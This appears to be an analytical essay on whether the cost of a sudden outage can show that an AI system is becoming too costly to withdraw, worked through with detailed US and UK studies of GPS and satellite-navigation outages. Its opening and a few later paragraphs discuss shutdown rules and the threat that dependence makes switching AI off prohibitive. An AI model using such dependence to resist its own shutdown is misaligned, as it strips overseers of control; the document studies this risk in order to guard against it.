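# Using the cost of a sudden outage to judge whether an AI system can still be withdrawn

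## What can the cost of an outage say about whether a system can be withdrawn?

Companies, hospitals and government offices now rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems for part of their daily work. An operator or a government may want to switch such a system off, for instance because it proves unsafe. They may have the legal right and the technical means to do so, and still find that it costs too much. Economists already estimate what people would lose if the electricity supply or GPS stopped without warning. Such an estimate, called an outage cost, might help show in advance whether an AI system is becoming too expensive to switch off.

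Lawmakers have mostly attended to the right and the means to shut a system down. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) collects the main provisions. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown before they began training a large model. It would also have required them to consider, when using the shutdown, whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. A stop button does not reduce that disruption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machine but have no workable alternative, so that intervening gets harder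 and harder.

### The terms

A small shop that takes card payments through one company's terminal can illustrate three terms. *Outage cost* is the loss caused when a service stops without warning, over a stated time and for a stated group of users. For the shop, it might be the sales missed on a Saturday when the terminal stops working. *Withdrawal* is a deliberate decision to stop using a system, with or without notice and possibly for good, as when the owner leaves the payment company at the end of the month. *Withdrawability* is the degree to which those responsible for a system could withdraw it at a cost and speed they could accept. It is higher for an owner who can get a rival terminal in two days than for one who would wait a year.

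Three more terms describe what reduces the harm from an outage. A *fallback* is anything that can do the work when the system is gone, such as staff, older equipment, a rival service or, in the shop, enough change in the drawer. *Holdover* is how long users can carry on normally after the service stops. Some card terminals store payments while the line is down and send them later, so customers notice nothing for a few hours. *Adaptation* is the recovery of output during the outage as users find or build substitutes. In the shop, regular customers are bringing cash by the third day, and the owner has borrowed a terminal from a neighbour.

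Losses also differ in who bears them. *Direct loss* falls on the users of the failed service as lost revenue and extra expense, in this case the shop's missed sales and overtime. *Indirect loss* falls on suppliers, customers and the public. For example, the baker sells the shop fewer loaves that week.

### Benefit forgone and outage cost

The value of a service depends on what an analyst compares it with, which economists call the *counterfactual*. The *benefit forgone* by withdrawing a system is what it adds over the next best alternative, once users have had time to switch. If a rival terminal would cost the shop £10 a day more in fees, the benefit forgone is £10 a day. Outage cost uses a much harsher counterfactual, in which the service stops without warning and users have only what is already in the building. A shop with no change in the drawer might lose £600 in a day.

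GPS is a real example of the same gap. In *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)*, O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues (2019) used both counterfactuals. To value the benefits from 1984 to 2017, they assumed for most industries that without GPS the United States would have extended a network like Loran, an older system of radio navigation from land stations. To value a 30-day outage, they allowed each industry only the backup it had at the time. Loran was no longer available because the United States had switched it off in favour of GPS. They therefore put the historical benefit for shipping at "negligible" but still expected significant consequences from an outage, particularly for ports and for the safety of recreational boaters. Closing Loran was enough to cause this difference, without GPS becoming more useful to sailors.

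*The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2023), which the consultancy London Economics wrote for the UK government, gives figures for both measures, broken down by use. GNSS is the general name for GPS and its foreign equivalents. The report measures yearly benefits against a world that never adopted satellite navigation, and losses from a seven-day outage against a world in which it works fully. The table's third column is the yearly benefit divided by the number of weeks in a year.

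| Use of satellite navigation | Benefit per year | One week's share | Loss in a seven-day outage | Loss as a multiple of one week's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating emergency vehicles and staff | £110.4m | £2.1m | £1,968.7m | about 930 |
| Surveying | £127.5m | £2.4m | £526.5m | about 215 |
| Road navigation | £3,956.4m | £76m | £1,599.4m | about 21 |
| Medical deliveries | £256.0m | £4.9m | £4.9m | 1 |
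| Timing of financial trades | £1.7m | £0.03m | none | 0 |

For all uses together, the multiple is about 29. The emergency services stand out because control rooms would immediately have to manage with extra staff and slower responses, without having prepared. Trading firms and stock exchanges lose nothing because their own clocks are accurate enough for them to carry on for more than a week. For the medical deliveries row, the analysts probably assumed that a week without the service loses only that week's benefit.

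These are modelled figures based partly on interviews with about twenty experts, and I would not rely on any single row. The differences between rows are interesting because they have little to do with how useful each service is. They arise partly because old methods become harder to return to. Drivers could in principle go back to paper maps, but the UK analysts expect that many people no longer have the equipment or the skill.

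### The basic formula

An outage cost is a sum over groups of users and over days. For each group, take the value per day that depends on the service and multiply it by the share of the function that the group has lost that day. Add up the days, add the cost of clearing the backlog afterwards, and then add up the groups:

$$C = \sum_{g} \left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_g \, s_{g,t} + B_g \right)$$

Here $C$ is the outage cost, $g$ a group of users, $t$ the day and $T$ the length of the outage in days. $V_g$ is the daily value that depends on the service, $s_{g,t}$ is the share lost on day $t$, between 0 and 1, and $B_g$ is the backlog cost.

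Suppose £1,000 a day of the shop's earnings depends on card payments, and the terminal is down for five days. On day one it stores payments, so the share lost is 0. The share is 0.6 on day two, 0.4 on day three as customers start to bring cash, and 0.1 on days four and five, when the shop uses the borrowed terminal. The shares add up to 1.2, so the shop loses £1,200. Sorting out the stored payments takes an evening and costs another £150, bringing the total to £1,350. Multiplying £1,000 by five days would give £5,000, because it leaves out holdover and adaptation, which are both included in $s$.

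$V$ is the hardest number to get right. Electricity regulators face the same difficulty with the *value of lost load*, the price they put on a unit of electricity that customers demand but do not receive. The *Study on the Estimation of the Value of Lost Load* (2018), which the consultancy CEPA wrote for the EU's agency of energy regulators, mainly estimates this value from published statistics. It treats electricity as an input to production and leisure, and derives the loss from data on economic output, electricity use and wages. This method can go wrong for industries that produce a lot with little electricity. CEPA's median for construction was €17.76 per kilowatt-hour, against less than €1 for a number of other industries, and CEPA warns that a high figure may hide the fact that electricity matters less to the industry in question. An analyst would make the same mistake by crediting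 a law firm's entire income to the AI system that drafts some of its letters.

The other approach is to survey customers. NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain*, also by a consultancy, does this and arrives at £23,271 per megawatt-hour. NERA doubts that the result should be reported as a price per unit. Customers care more about avoiding a power cut in winter than in summer, but they also use more electricity in winter, so the winter value per unit comes out lower. A cost per query for an AI outage could be misread in the same way.

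Indirect losses enter the formula as additional groups. The UK analysts expect a satellite outage to slow all motorists, including those who never use the satellites, and expect lower farm yields to reduce the output of food processors. But adding the baker's lost sales to the shop's counts some of the same money twice.

The backlog term is easy to forget and can be large. The UK analysts estimate that if somebody jammed satellite signals around the port of Dover for a day, over 850 lorries would form a queue more than 10 kilometres long and almost 4,000 passengers would wait until the port had caught up. They put the loss at up to £334 million, the value of all the goods that pass through in a day. The actual loss would presumably be much lower, since most goods would still cross, only a little late.

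### How an outage differs from a withdrawal

The formula describes a sudden outage. A withdrawal can differ from one in how much notice users get, how long it lasts, whether rival services remain, and whether everyone loses the service at once.

Even short notice measurably lowers the cost of an outage. CEPA asked consumers about power cuts with and without a day's warning. For households, the warning lowered the cost of a two-hour cut by just under 50%, and of a two-day cut by less than 25%. Businesses, especially industrial ones, benefited less. This makes sense if a day is long enough to charge a phone but too short to buy a generator. Outage estimates usually don't account for notice. For example, the Texas estimates in Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) are for an unannounced cut on a weekday afternoon. An operator withdrawing an AI system might give months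 of notice, enough to hire and train people, and we can't estimate the value of that from a survey about one day's warning.

The hourly cost of an outage can fall or rise as the outage goes on. Households in CEPA's survey wanted more compensation for longer cuts, but less for each additional hour. The UK figures also show a falling daily cost, with £1,424 million for a 24-hour outage and £7,644 million for seven days, or about £1,092 million a day. But O'Connor and colleagues point out that equipment that keeps its own time after losing GPS gradually drifts, so some losses grow as the outage continues. Over a long withdrawal, the daily cost should fall towards the benefit forgone, provided that users can rebuild a fallback. The total may still be larger than that of a short outage. If the shop leaves its payment company for good and pays £10 a day in extra fees, its losses will exceed the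 £1,350 from the five-day outage after 135 days.

Whether rivals remain available during an outage depends on what stops. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that the Russian, European and Chinese satellite systems would fail together with GPS, although devices that receive GPS can also use them. Their estimate of about a billion dollars a day is therefore the cost of losing all satellite navigation. An order against one company's AI model would leave other companies' models running, so an estimate made the same way would overstate its cost, perhaps by a lot. But if the reason for the order is a danger that all models of that kind share, the order would have to cover the rivals too, and it would be right to assume that they all stop together.

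Losing a system everywhere at once is worse than losing it in one place because users share their fallbacks. If one shop's card terminal fails, its customers can go next door, and the neighbour gains most of what the shop loses. But if every terminal in the country fails, the neighbour can't take cards either, and the cash machines run empty. In the formula, the share $s$ that one group loses in a widespread failure depends on how many other groups are looking for the same substitutes. A government can avoid some of this by withdrawing a system one region or industry at a time, which is not possible in an outage.

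The cost of an outage is therefore not the cost of a withdrawal, but it could still be a warning sign. The claim to test is that a rising outage cost means the system is becoming harder to withdraw. The reasoning is that organisations which rely on a system let their fallbacks lapse, so each later interruption would do more harm. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) forecast this for AI in general, without giving figures. They compare AI with the power grid and write that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". Sienicki and Sienicki think this is avoidable, since independent fallback systems, rehearsed transitions and staff who keep their expertise would all lower the cost of an interruption.

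The cost of an outage can rise without making a system harder to withdraw. If a shop's card sales double and it increases the cash in its drawer in proportion, an outage costs it twice as much as before, but it can leave its payment company as easily as ever.

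## Where does the figure of a billion dollars a day for GPS come from?

The estimate that losing GPS would cost the United States a billion dollars a day comes from an addition to another study. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and timekeeping, had paid the non-profit RTI International to find out how much American businesses and consumers had gained from GPS since the 1980s. The Office of Space Commerce and a federal committee on satellite navigation then asked for a second analysis, of what a 30-day failure would cost, according to the office's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. The Department of Commerce chose the 30 days. O'Connor and colleagues, who did the work at RTI, considered such a long failure unlikely and did not know whether a solar storm or an attack could cause one.

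The study covers ten sectors. The researchers interviewed nearly 200 people who knew how particular industries use GPS, surveyed land surveyors and 1,000 smartphone users, and combined the answers with industry statistics. They recommend treating the estimated total benefit, $1.4 trillion from 1984 to 2017, as a "rough order of magnitude", and the outage estimate the same way. Taken literally, that means an outage estimated at a billion dollars a day could cost $300 million or $3 billion a day.

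### Two comparisons, two totals

Each sector has two figures because the study uses two counterfactuals. In the first, the government never opens GPS to civilians and keeps Loran running instead. By 1990 Loran's land stations covered the whole continental United States and could fix a position to within 18 to 90 metres, against 1.6 to 4 metres for GPS. The study credits GPS with no benefit wherever Loran would have been good enough. Phone companies, for example, could have used Loran to time their fixed lines and early mobile networks, but 4G needs a more precise clock. The benefit of GPS to that sector is the value that customers put on 4G's extra speed, which comes to $686 billion, about half of the $1.4 trillion.

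In the second counterfactual, GPS and its foreign equivalents stop without warning. Nobody can rebuild Loran in a month, so each sector has to manage with the clocks, charts and skills it already has.

The table shows both results. Telematics is the equipment companies use to track and dispatch their vehicles, and location services are mostly phone navigation.

| Sector | Benefit, 1984–2017 | Loss in a 30-day outage |
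|---|---|---|
| Maritime | negligible | $10.4bn |
| Telecommunications | $686.0bn | $9.8bn |
| Telematics | $325.2bn | $4.1bn |
| Location services | $215.7bn | $2.9bn |
| Offshore oil and gas | $45.9bn | $1.5bn |
| Mining | $12.4bn | $0.9bn |
| Surveying | $48.1bn | $0.3bn |
| Electricity | $15.7bn | $0.3bn |
| Finance | negligible | negligible |
| **Total without farming** | **$1,349.0bn** | **$30.3bn** |
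| Farming, if the outage falls in planting season | $5.8bn | $15.1bn |
| **Total with farming** | **$1,354.8bn** | **$45.4bn** |

The figure of a billion dollars a day comes from dividing $30.3 billion by 30 days. Shipping and phones account for two thirds of it, and shipping was included only because the Department of Homeland Security paid for it. O'Connor and colleagues had chosen their sectors by how much each needed the extra precision of GPS, and most sailors did not need it. Without that funding, the estimate would have been about $660 million a day.

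For telematics and location services, users lose roughly what a month of the service is worth to them. Vehicle fleets gain about $4.2 billion a month from GPS, and O'Connor and colleagues subtract a little because drivers who have learned to idle their engines less would presumably keep the habit. For phones, they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a month without navigation. The average was $8.11, or $1.83 billion for 226 million users. They add $0.46 billion for the harm to health from exhaust fumes when people without directions drive further. They also add $0.57 billion for half the value of other location features, assuming app developers could partly replace GPS with the position of the nearest phone mast. In both sectors, people who lose GPS end up about as well off as people who never had it, which is not the case in the three largest remaining calculations.

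### Phone networks get worse by the day

A mobile base station needs precise time to hand a moving caller over to the next station. Each station has its own clock, which GPS keeps correcting. If the signal stops, the clock drifts. A cheap clock may stay accurate enough for a few hours, and an atomic clock for more than a month. The United States had over 300,000 base stations at the end of 2016, so operators had a strong reason to buy cheap clocks. The fixed-line network has atomic clocks, and O'Connor and colleagues leave it out of their estimate of the loss because 62% of the experts who answered expected it to keep working largely as normal.

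The experts agreed that most base stations would work normally for the first 24 hours. They expected calls to start dropping and data to slow down after 48 hours, and every handover to fail eventually, so that callers would have to stand still to stay connected. One expert expected the mobile networks to fail completely after about two weeks, while several others thought that some service, probably voice and text, would remain after 30 days.

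Seven of the experts were willing to describe the whole month. O'Connor and colleagues turned each description into a curve showing the percentage of normal service on each day, and averaged the seven curves. They then multiplied the share of service lost each day by what the mobile companies earn in a day, about $550 million:

| Day of the outage | Share of mobile service lost | Loss that day |
|---|---|---|
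| 1 | 7% | $37m |
| 4 | 40% | $222m |
| 15 | 65% | $357m |
| 30 | 78% | $431m |

The total for the 30 days is $9.8 billion. The calculation uses the basic formula for an outage cost, with one group of users and no backlog. The figures are low at the start because of holdover.

A third of the national total rests on forecasts from only seven people. None of them worked for a network operator at the time, because the operators declined or ignored every interview request. Averaging the forecasts also hides contradictions between them. If one expert expects no service on day 30 and another expects working text messages, the average describes a network that neither predicted. To get a range, O'Connor and colleagues add and subtract one standard deviation, a measure of how far the seven differ, which gives $5.5 billion to $14.2 billion. The upper curve has no cap, and from day 22 it exceeds everything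 the mobile companies earn.

Revenue probably understates what customers would lose, since someone who cannot call an ambulance or take a card payment loses more than the price of the contract. The average user paid $41.50 a month in 2016, and the outage estimate values the entire phone service at about that amount. In its calculation of the historical benefit, the same study uses nearly the same figure, about $42 a month per user in 2017, for the extra speed of 4G alone.

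### Ports stop, recover and then have a queue to clear

Large container ports use GPS to record where in the yard they have stacked each container. O'Connor and colleagues count losses only at the ten American ports that handle more than 500,000 standard containers of imports a year. Smaller ports do most of this work by hand, so an outage would hardly affect them.

The experts expected most large terminals to nearly stop, then recover to perhaps half of normal output as staff went back to manual methods. O'Connor and colleagues assume that this recovery takes 15 days and that output then stays at half until GPS returns. They add up the days of delay across all containers and multiply the total by what customers would pay to avoid a day's delay.

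The queue keeps growing while the port recovers, because more containers arrive each day than leave. If output climbs steadily from zero to half its normal level over 15 days and then stays there, the port is almost 19 days' work behind on day 30. More than half of the loss, $3.6 billion out of $6.7 billion, therefore occurs after GPS is back.

How much a port loses after the outage depends on its spare capacity. Los Angeles normally uses 75% of its yard, so it can't work much faster than usual to catch up, and $1.5 billion of its $2.3 billion loss comes after the outage. Savannah uses 36% and could clear its backlog quickly, so only $46 million of its $351 million loss comes after the outage. Counting losses only until the signal returned would miss two thirds of the damage in Los Angeles and about an eighth in Savannah.

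The 15 days are a guess. If ports reached half output in 7 days, the loss would be $5.1 billion, and if they needed the full 30 days it would be $9.8 billion. O'Connor and colleagues compare their result with two earlier studies of port closures. One put the cost of closing all West Coast ports for 20 days at about $51 billion in 2017 dollars, and the other put a month without Los Angeles and Long Beach at $27 billion. Those studies assumed complete closure and included damage to the rest of the economy, so their estimates should be higher. There is some evidence that the damage spreads. In 2002 a labour dispute shut 29 West Coast ports for ten days, and by the fourth day a car factory in Fremont, California, had stopped production for lack of one part. On the other hand, the GPS estimate assumes that no ship diverts to a smaller port that still works, which makes the loss look larger.

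Ports make up 65% of the maritime loss. Most of the rest is the enjoyment that people would lose by taking fewer boat trips, valued at $3.3 billion, which is more than a tenth of the national total. O'Connor and colleagues start from about two billion days of recreational boating a year and use published estimates of what a day is worth to the boater, between $85 and $125 depending on the type of boating. They then estimate from interviews what share of those days people would give up, from 30–50% for sea anglers down to 3–7% for people in canoes and sailing boats. They assume that nobody postpones a trip. Economists are right to count lost enjoyment as a loss, but a government deciding whether it could switch something off would probably give it less weight than late medicines or idle factories.

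### Farms have about two weeks to plant

American farmers use GPS to steer tractors, to map soil and yields, and to vary the amount of seed and fertiliser across a field. O'Connor and colleagues estimate the loss for six crops with a short formula:

$$L = \sum_{c} Q_c \, P_c \, A_c \, S_c$$

Here $Q_c$ is the average yearly production of crop $c$, $P_c$ its average price, $A_c$ the share of its land on which farmers use GPS, and $S_c$ the share of the harvest they would lose. For corn, production times price is $60.6 billion, the share of land is 83% and the share lost is 17%, which gives about $8.5 billion. Soybeans add $5.1 billion. Spring wheat, cotton, rice and peanuts together add another $1.5 billion, for a total of $15.1 billion.

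The 17% is the average answer from 22 experts who were asked what would happen if GPS failed during spring planting. Their answers ranged from 5% to 50%. Since the formula is a simple product, the lowest answer would give a loss of roughly $4 billion and the highest $44 billion. The 83% is also uncertain. In 2010, the last year with survey data for corn, farmers used GPS steering on 45% of the land, and O'Connor and colleagues extended the trend to get the figure for 2017. They also keep prices fixed. If the country lost a seventh of its corn, the price would surely rise, which would move some of the loss from farmers to buyers.

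The season matters so much because the planting window for many crops is only about 15 days. One expert estimated that each day outside it reduces the yield by a bushel an acre. A farmer who misses the window has to wait a year, while a factory can make up a lost week with overtime the next month. The experts' average estimate of the loss from an outage during autumn planting was 10%, and they expected much smaller effects at other times.

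### How an outage can cost more than the system ever gave

Farmers gained $5.8 billion from GPS in the twenty years to 2017 and could lose more than twice that in a one-month outage. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the gain is profit after paying for the equipment and the loss is revenue before any costs. Even so, it is odd that losing a tool that raised profits by a few per cent could reduce a harvest by 17%. Farmers who never bought the equipment would lose nothing in an outage, so those who use it would do much worse than those who don't.

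The experts attributed this to how farms had changed in the meantime. Farmers who could steer by satellite bought larger machines. Many of the new planters are too wide for a driver to keep track of the rows by eye, and they have no row markers, the mechanical arms that scratch a line for the driver to follow. Refitting them within a month would be very hard. Many operators have not planted without GPS for years and would leave gaps or go over the same ground twice. Most of the experts thought farmers would still manage to plant, but later and less well.

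The historical gain at sea was zero, because Loran had been good enough for almost everything sailors did. Fishermen were among the last to give it up. Loran was less accurate than GPS but better at bringing them back to the same spot, and they still refer to many fishing grounds by their Loran coordinates. They bought GPS sets once the government had switched Loran off. O'Connor and colleagues estimated that GPS gave fishermen no advantage over Loran, but the fishermen they interviewed expected to lose 75% to 90% of their revenue in a month without GPS.

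Cruise lines also used Loran and lost it, but the study puts their cost in a GPS outage at practically nothing. They differ from the fishing boats mostly because they still train their navigators in older methods that are rarely needed, including steering by the stars. One company described a ship that lost GPS twice in the Baltic over four days and kept to its schedule, with more work for the people on the bridge.

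Loran, the fallback for GPS, began to disappear well before the government turned off its transmitters. By 1994 the government's commitment to Loran was in doubt, and phone companies responded by spending more on equipment that depended on GPS. By the end only a few of them still used Loran as a backup and asked the government to keep it. Each decision was reasonable, since there was little point in maintaining two systems when the better one was free. Together they turned GPS from a convenience into a system whose sudden loss would cost shipping $10.4 billion a month.

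But that figure is a poor guide to whether shipping could give up GPS for good. With enough notice, the government could restore Loran first, and the sector would then be about as well off as it is now. O'Connor and colleagues cite an earlier study, which estimated that maintaining an improved Loran, or four satellites to do the same job, would cost about $46 million a year. Users would also have to buy new receivers, and ports would need a local positioning system, because even improved Loran is too coarse to find one container in a stack. Some ports abroad already use such systems. A sudden outage would therefore be very costly for shipping, but GPS looks fairly easy to withdraw from the sector if those responsible have years to prepare.

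The $15 billion for farming assumes that the outage comes in the worst weeks of the year. Someone withdrawing the system on purpose could announce it in the autumn, giving farmers the winter to refit their planters and practise without it. Farmers would then lose closer to the yearly benefit, about $730 million in 2017.

### How much the headline can tell us

The billion dollars a day is an average, and the losses would change over the course of an outage. Phone service would get steadily worse, while ports would get the least done at the beginning and then improve. Tugs and towboats would have the sharpest early loss. The law requires them to carry electronic charts and a tracking device that both depend on GPS, so they would have to stop until the Coast Guard changed the rules, which one expert thought might take a few days. After that they would work 20–25% less efficiently. The Coast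 Guard could prevent the stoppage by writing the exemption in advance.

The average is especially misleading for short outages. Dividing the phone sector's total evenly by day would put a three-day outage at $980 million, but the curve gives only $250 million, because the clocks stay accurate at first. A daily figure means little for farming, since a two-week failure in April could do most of the damage of a month-long one, and a failure in January very little. Doma, Bor and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Economic Impacts of Disruption to Global Positioning System (GPS) Services*, still describe the cost of disruptions of different lengths as a significant gap in knowledge, and set out to model it for 20 industries.

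The study leaves out sectors that use GPS but could have managed with something else, such as aviation and forestry, and O'Connor and colleagues say that their outage figure is therefore an underestimate. The maritime result suggests that the gap could be large. Maritime was one of these sectors, and when Homeland Security paid to add it, it became the largest loss in the table apart from farming in planting season. The total also puts no value on deaths from accidents or late help, although the experts expected more boating accidents, and ambulances would take longer to find callers. The estimate for vehicle fleets assumes that drivers can still phone their dispatchers, while the estimate for phones has most of the network failing. All of this pushes the total down. The assumptions that no ship changes port and nobody postpones a boat trip push it up, though probably by less.

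The choice of survey question matters at least as much. The $8.11 for phone navigation is what people would pay to keep it for a month. O'Connor and colleagues also asked how much money people would want in return for giving it up, and the average answer was $98.35. They used the lower figure to be cautious. With the higher one, navigation alone would cost about $22 billion instead of $1.8 billion, and the national total would rise from $30 billion to about $51 billion, well above the study's range of $16 billion to $35 billion. The second question arguably suits an outage better, because people would be losing a service they already have. But answers to such questions are often inflated, since nobody has to accept the deal.

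No real event shows which figure is closer. In 2016 North Korea jammed GPS signals in parts of South Korea for six days, and interference was reported on 1,007 aircraft and 715 ships and at 1,786 phone base stations. O'Connor and colleagues found no study of what the jamming had cost. It was also local and varied in strength, so its cost would have been a poor guide to the cost of a complete failure.

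In *The billon-dollar-a-day GPS mistake?*, Goward (2022), the figure's best-known critic, argues that it is much too low. The American economy produces more than $60 billion a day, so a billion is less than 1.7% of daily output. He finds this implausible for a system on which nearly all critical infrastructure depends, and expects that the economy would shrink for quite a while. He compares a GPS failure to the Texas power crisis of February 2021, which caused an estimated $195 billion in losses and at least 57 deaths. Goward is president of a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS, and he gives no estimate of his own. The Texas comparison also assumes much of what he needs to show, because Texans lost their electricity, whereas O'Connor and colleagues estimate that a GPS failure would cost the power sector only $275 million for the month. His criticism of what the study leaves out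 is stronger.

Goward also complains that the number doesn't work as a warning, because a billion dollars a day impresses the public but seems minor to officials who handle budgets in the trillions. RTI International's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, by contrast, concludes from the same number that the loss far outweighs the cost of building backup systems. That doesn't follow without an estimate of how likely an outage is. If a month-long failure had a 1% chance of happening in any year, the expected loss would be about $300 million a year, several times the $46 million quoted above for an improved Loran. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be about $30 million a year, less than the Loran figure.

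Other published figures differ from the billion a day for mundane reasons. Aviation Week's headline, *GPS Outage Would Cost $1B Per Day*, gives the flat daily rate without the planting season. The study's executive summary allows for losses up to 50% higher in April and May, which gives the $45 billion total. The slides that O'Connor and colleagues presented in August 2019 have a loosely worded line that farm damage in planting season "could increase 30-day losses to $15 billion". Read literally, that is less than the $30.3 billion on the same slide, but in the report the $15 billion is clearly an addition. The Heritage Foundation puts the total benefits of GPS at about $1.7 trillion instead of $1.4 trillion, perhaps because of inflation since 2017.

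*The Economic Benefits of Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* (O'Connor, 2025) appears to be the 2019 study republished as a monograph. It describes the same period from 1984 to 2017, the same two perspectives and the same nearly 200 experts, and its abstract gives no new outage figure. The estimate of a billion dollars a day therefore still reflects the economy of about 2017, when fewer than a third of American commercial vehicles carried telematics and phone companies had not yet launched 5G, which needs even more precise timing than 4G.

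## Can repeated estimates show dependence growing and fallback shrinking?

The American study describes one moment, around 2017. Judging whether a country is becoming more dependent on a system requires at least two estimates made in much the same way, and the UK has them for satellite navigation. London Economics' *Economic impact to the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (2017) estimates a loss of £5.2 billion for five days without the satellites. The same consultancy repeated the exercise in 2021, and its update, which the UK government published in 2023, estimates a loss of £7.6 billion for seven days.

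The headline figure rose by almost half, mainly because a Cabinet Office working group had set a longer worst-case outage. The estimated loss per day rose only about 6%, from £1,031 million to £1,092 million, while the estimated yearly benefit of satellite navigation doubled, from the £6.7 billion that the trade magazine GeoConnexion reported in 2017 to £13.6 billion. The two estimates are only about three years apart because the update uses economic data for 2019, to avoid the distortions of the pandemic.

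### Why the estimate rose

The analysts split the increase into five parts:

| Step | Change in the loss |
|---|---|
| 2017 estimate, five days | £5,153.5m |
| Longer scenario | +£2,061.4m |
| New applications | +£10.0m |
| Wider use | +£1,173.9m |
| Higher valuations | +£398.6m |
| Better holdover and resilience | −£1,171.1m |
| Sum of the steps | £7,626.3m |
| Published total, seven days | £7,644m |

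The steps add up to about £18 million less than the published total. That gap is too small to matter, and the update contains larger discrepancies. For example, the loss from cancelled trains is £100 million in the tables and £189 million in the chapter on rail.

Wider use added £1,174 million and better fallback removed £1,171 million, so the two almost cancelled out. Higher valuations reflect changes in prices, such as the value of a minute saved by an ambulance, not changes in dependence. Without them, a day's outage cost about £1,035 million in the update, almost the same as in 2017.

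But this balance comes from large changes in opposite directions. Multiplying the 2017 figures by 1.4 to allow for the longer outage gives a loss of about £2.1 billion in the emergency services, while the update's estimate is £3.5 billion. For road navigation, the same calculation gives £2.7 billion, while the update's estimate is £1.6 billion.

Smartphones partly explain both. Drivers were moving from built-in navigation devices to phones, which can also find their position from Wi-Fi hotspots and phone masts, so a satellite outage would affect drivers less. Phones had also begun to send a caller's location to the emergency services automatically, on Android from 2016 and on iPhones from 2018. This helped control rooms a lot, and they would lose that help in an outage.

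Greater dependence does not explain all the growth in the emergency services' losses, though. "Wider use" in the table covers both a larger share of people relying on satellites and a larger number of people or calls. The loss from being unable to track police cars, fire engines and ambulances nearly doubled, to £1,969 million, although the analysts assumed that the services relied on tracking exactly as much as in 2017. The loss grew because the outage was longer, there were more calls, and each minute of delay had a higher price. A control room that gets 10% more calls would lose more in an outage even if its staff could work from a paper map as well as before.

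The figures for the emergency services also rest on very little evidence, and the analysts had no outage in which to check their assumptions. They assume that 3% of emergency calls would go unanswered, about 19,000 in a week, and price each at roughly £76,000, the average value of preventing a road accident. They also assume that the police and fire services would take two minutes longer to arrive and ambulances four, and they price the delay at £990 a minute, a figure derived from a 2004 Swedish study. Together these assumptions produce a loss of £3.2 billion, 42% of the national total.

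The allowance for the longer scenario is also crude. Multiplying by 1.4 assumes that the sixth and seventh days cost as much as the average of the first five. But drivers adapt in the update's own model of road traffic, where London journeys take 60% longer on the first day, 51% longer on the second and 23% longer on the seventh. With that adaptation, seven days cost only 22% more than five. If the 2017 estimate had drivers adapting at the same speed, the analysts overstated the effect of the longer scenario on road navigation by about £340 million. Since the total is fixed, the other steps would have to account for that amount, and the effect of wider use would exceed that of better fallback after all.

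### What the estimates miss about fallback

The improvement on the roads depends on phones finding their position without satellites, which they do partly through mobile networks. The update counts no loss for those networks. The 2017 study concluded that they could withstand a five-day outage, and the analysts assumed without new analysis that they could also withstand seven days. Experts in the American study expected mobile service to start failing after about 48 hours. British networks may have better clocks. If they don't, drivers would lose part of their new fallback within days, and many emergency calls would not connect.

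The estimates also can't show people losing their skills. The analysts did consider this for farming. Before satellite steering, tractor drivers overlapped their passes over a field by about 30 centimetres, and satellite steering cut this to 4. The analysts assume that a farmer who has relied on satellites for a decade would now overlap twice as much as farmers did before. The factor of two is a guess, supported by anecdotes from interviews. They note that nobody has recently run large experiments on how traditional skills decline, among farmers or anyone else.

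If farmers' skills got much worse between one study and the next, the estimate would not change unless somebody had tested those skills. The £1,171 million for better holdover and resilience therefore mostly reflects changes in equipment, which analysts can look up in market data.

The estimates are probably optimistic about equipment too. The analysts assume that existing backups would work as planned and take interviewees at their word, although they warn that some might be complacent or reluctant to admit a weakness.

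### The loss compared with the ordinary benefit

The table below shows outage losses divided by a week's ordinary benefit for whole sectors, as the introduction did for a few uses of satellite navigation. London Economics does not publish these ratios, which are calculated from the update's figures.

| Sector | One week's benefit | Loss in a seven-day outage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | £0.4m | £139.9m | about 370 |
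| Maritime | £10.9m | £1,500.2m | about 140 |
| Emergency services | £111.3m | £3,533.9m | about 32 |
| Agriculture | £10.1m | £223.6m | about 22 |
| Road | £108.8m | £1,659.9m | about 15 |
| Aviation | £3.6m | £4.0m | about 1 |
| Finance | £0.03m | none | 0 |
| Other sectors | £16.1m | £583.0m | about 36 |
| **All sectors** | **£261.2m** | **£7,644m** | **about 29** |

A ratio of 0 means that the fallback outlasts the outage. The best evidence for this comes from finance. In the year to March 2016, a detector at the London Stock Exchange recorded more than 1,000 episodes of jamming that lasted at least 30 seconds, and trading continued. The longest lasted only 42 minutes, so this is weak evidence about a week-long outage. But suppliers told the analysts that about 90% of financial institutions have atomic clocks that can last at least 30 to 45 days.

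A ratio of about 1 can mean that users lose only the improvement satellites gave them, as with airliners, which carry several other navigation systems. It can also mean that nobody modelled the outage. Most of the loss in aviation comes from crop-monitoring drones, for which the analysts simply count one week's benefit as lost.

A high ratio can mean that the fallback has decayed, but there are other causes. In agriculture, poorer steering accounts for only £20 million of the £224 million loss. Most of the rest is a 13% loss of one season's cereals, because the analysts assume that a week's outage at a bad time does lasting damage. On the roads, drivers would lose £76 million of ordinary benefit, and congestion accounts for the other £1,524 million of the loss from road navigation. Even farmers with excellent skills and drivers with good maps could suffer the crop losses and congestion.

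Rail and maritime have the highest ratios mostly because the analysts did not put a value on some of the benefits. Port operations, from container terminals to lorry ferries, account for £1,309 million of the loss, but the analysts give no figure for what ports gain from satellites in normal times. They cite a McKinsey study which found that automation can make ports up to 15% less efficient. Without port operations, the maritime ratio falls from 140 to about 18. Without train doors and cancelled trains, which also have a loss but no benefit figure, the rail ratio falls from 370 to about 3.

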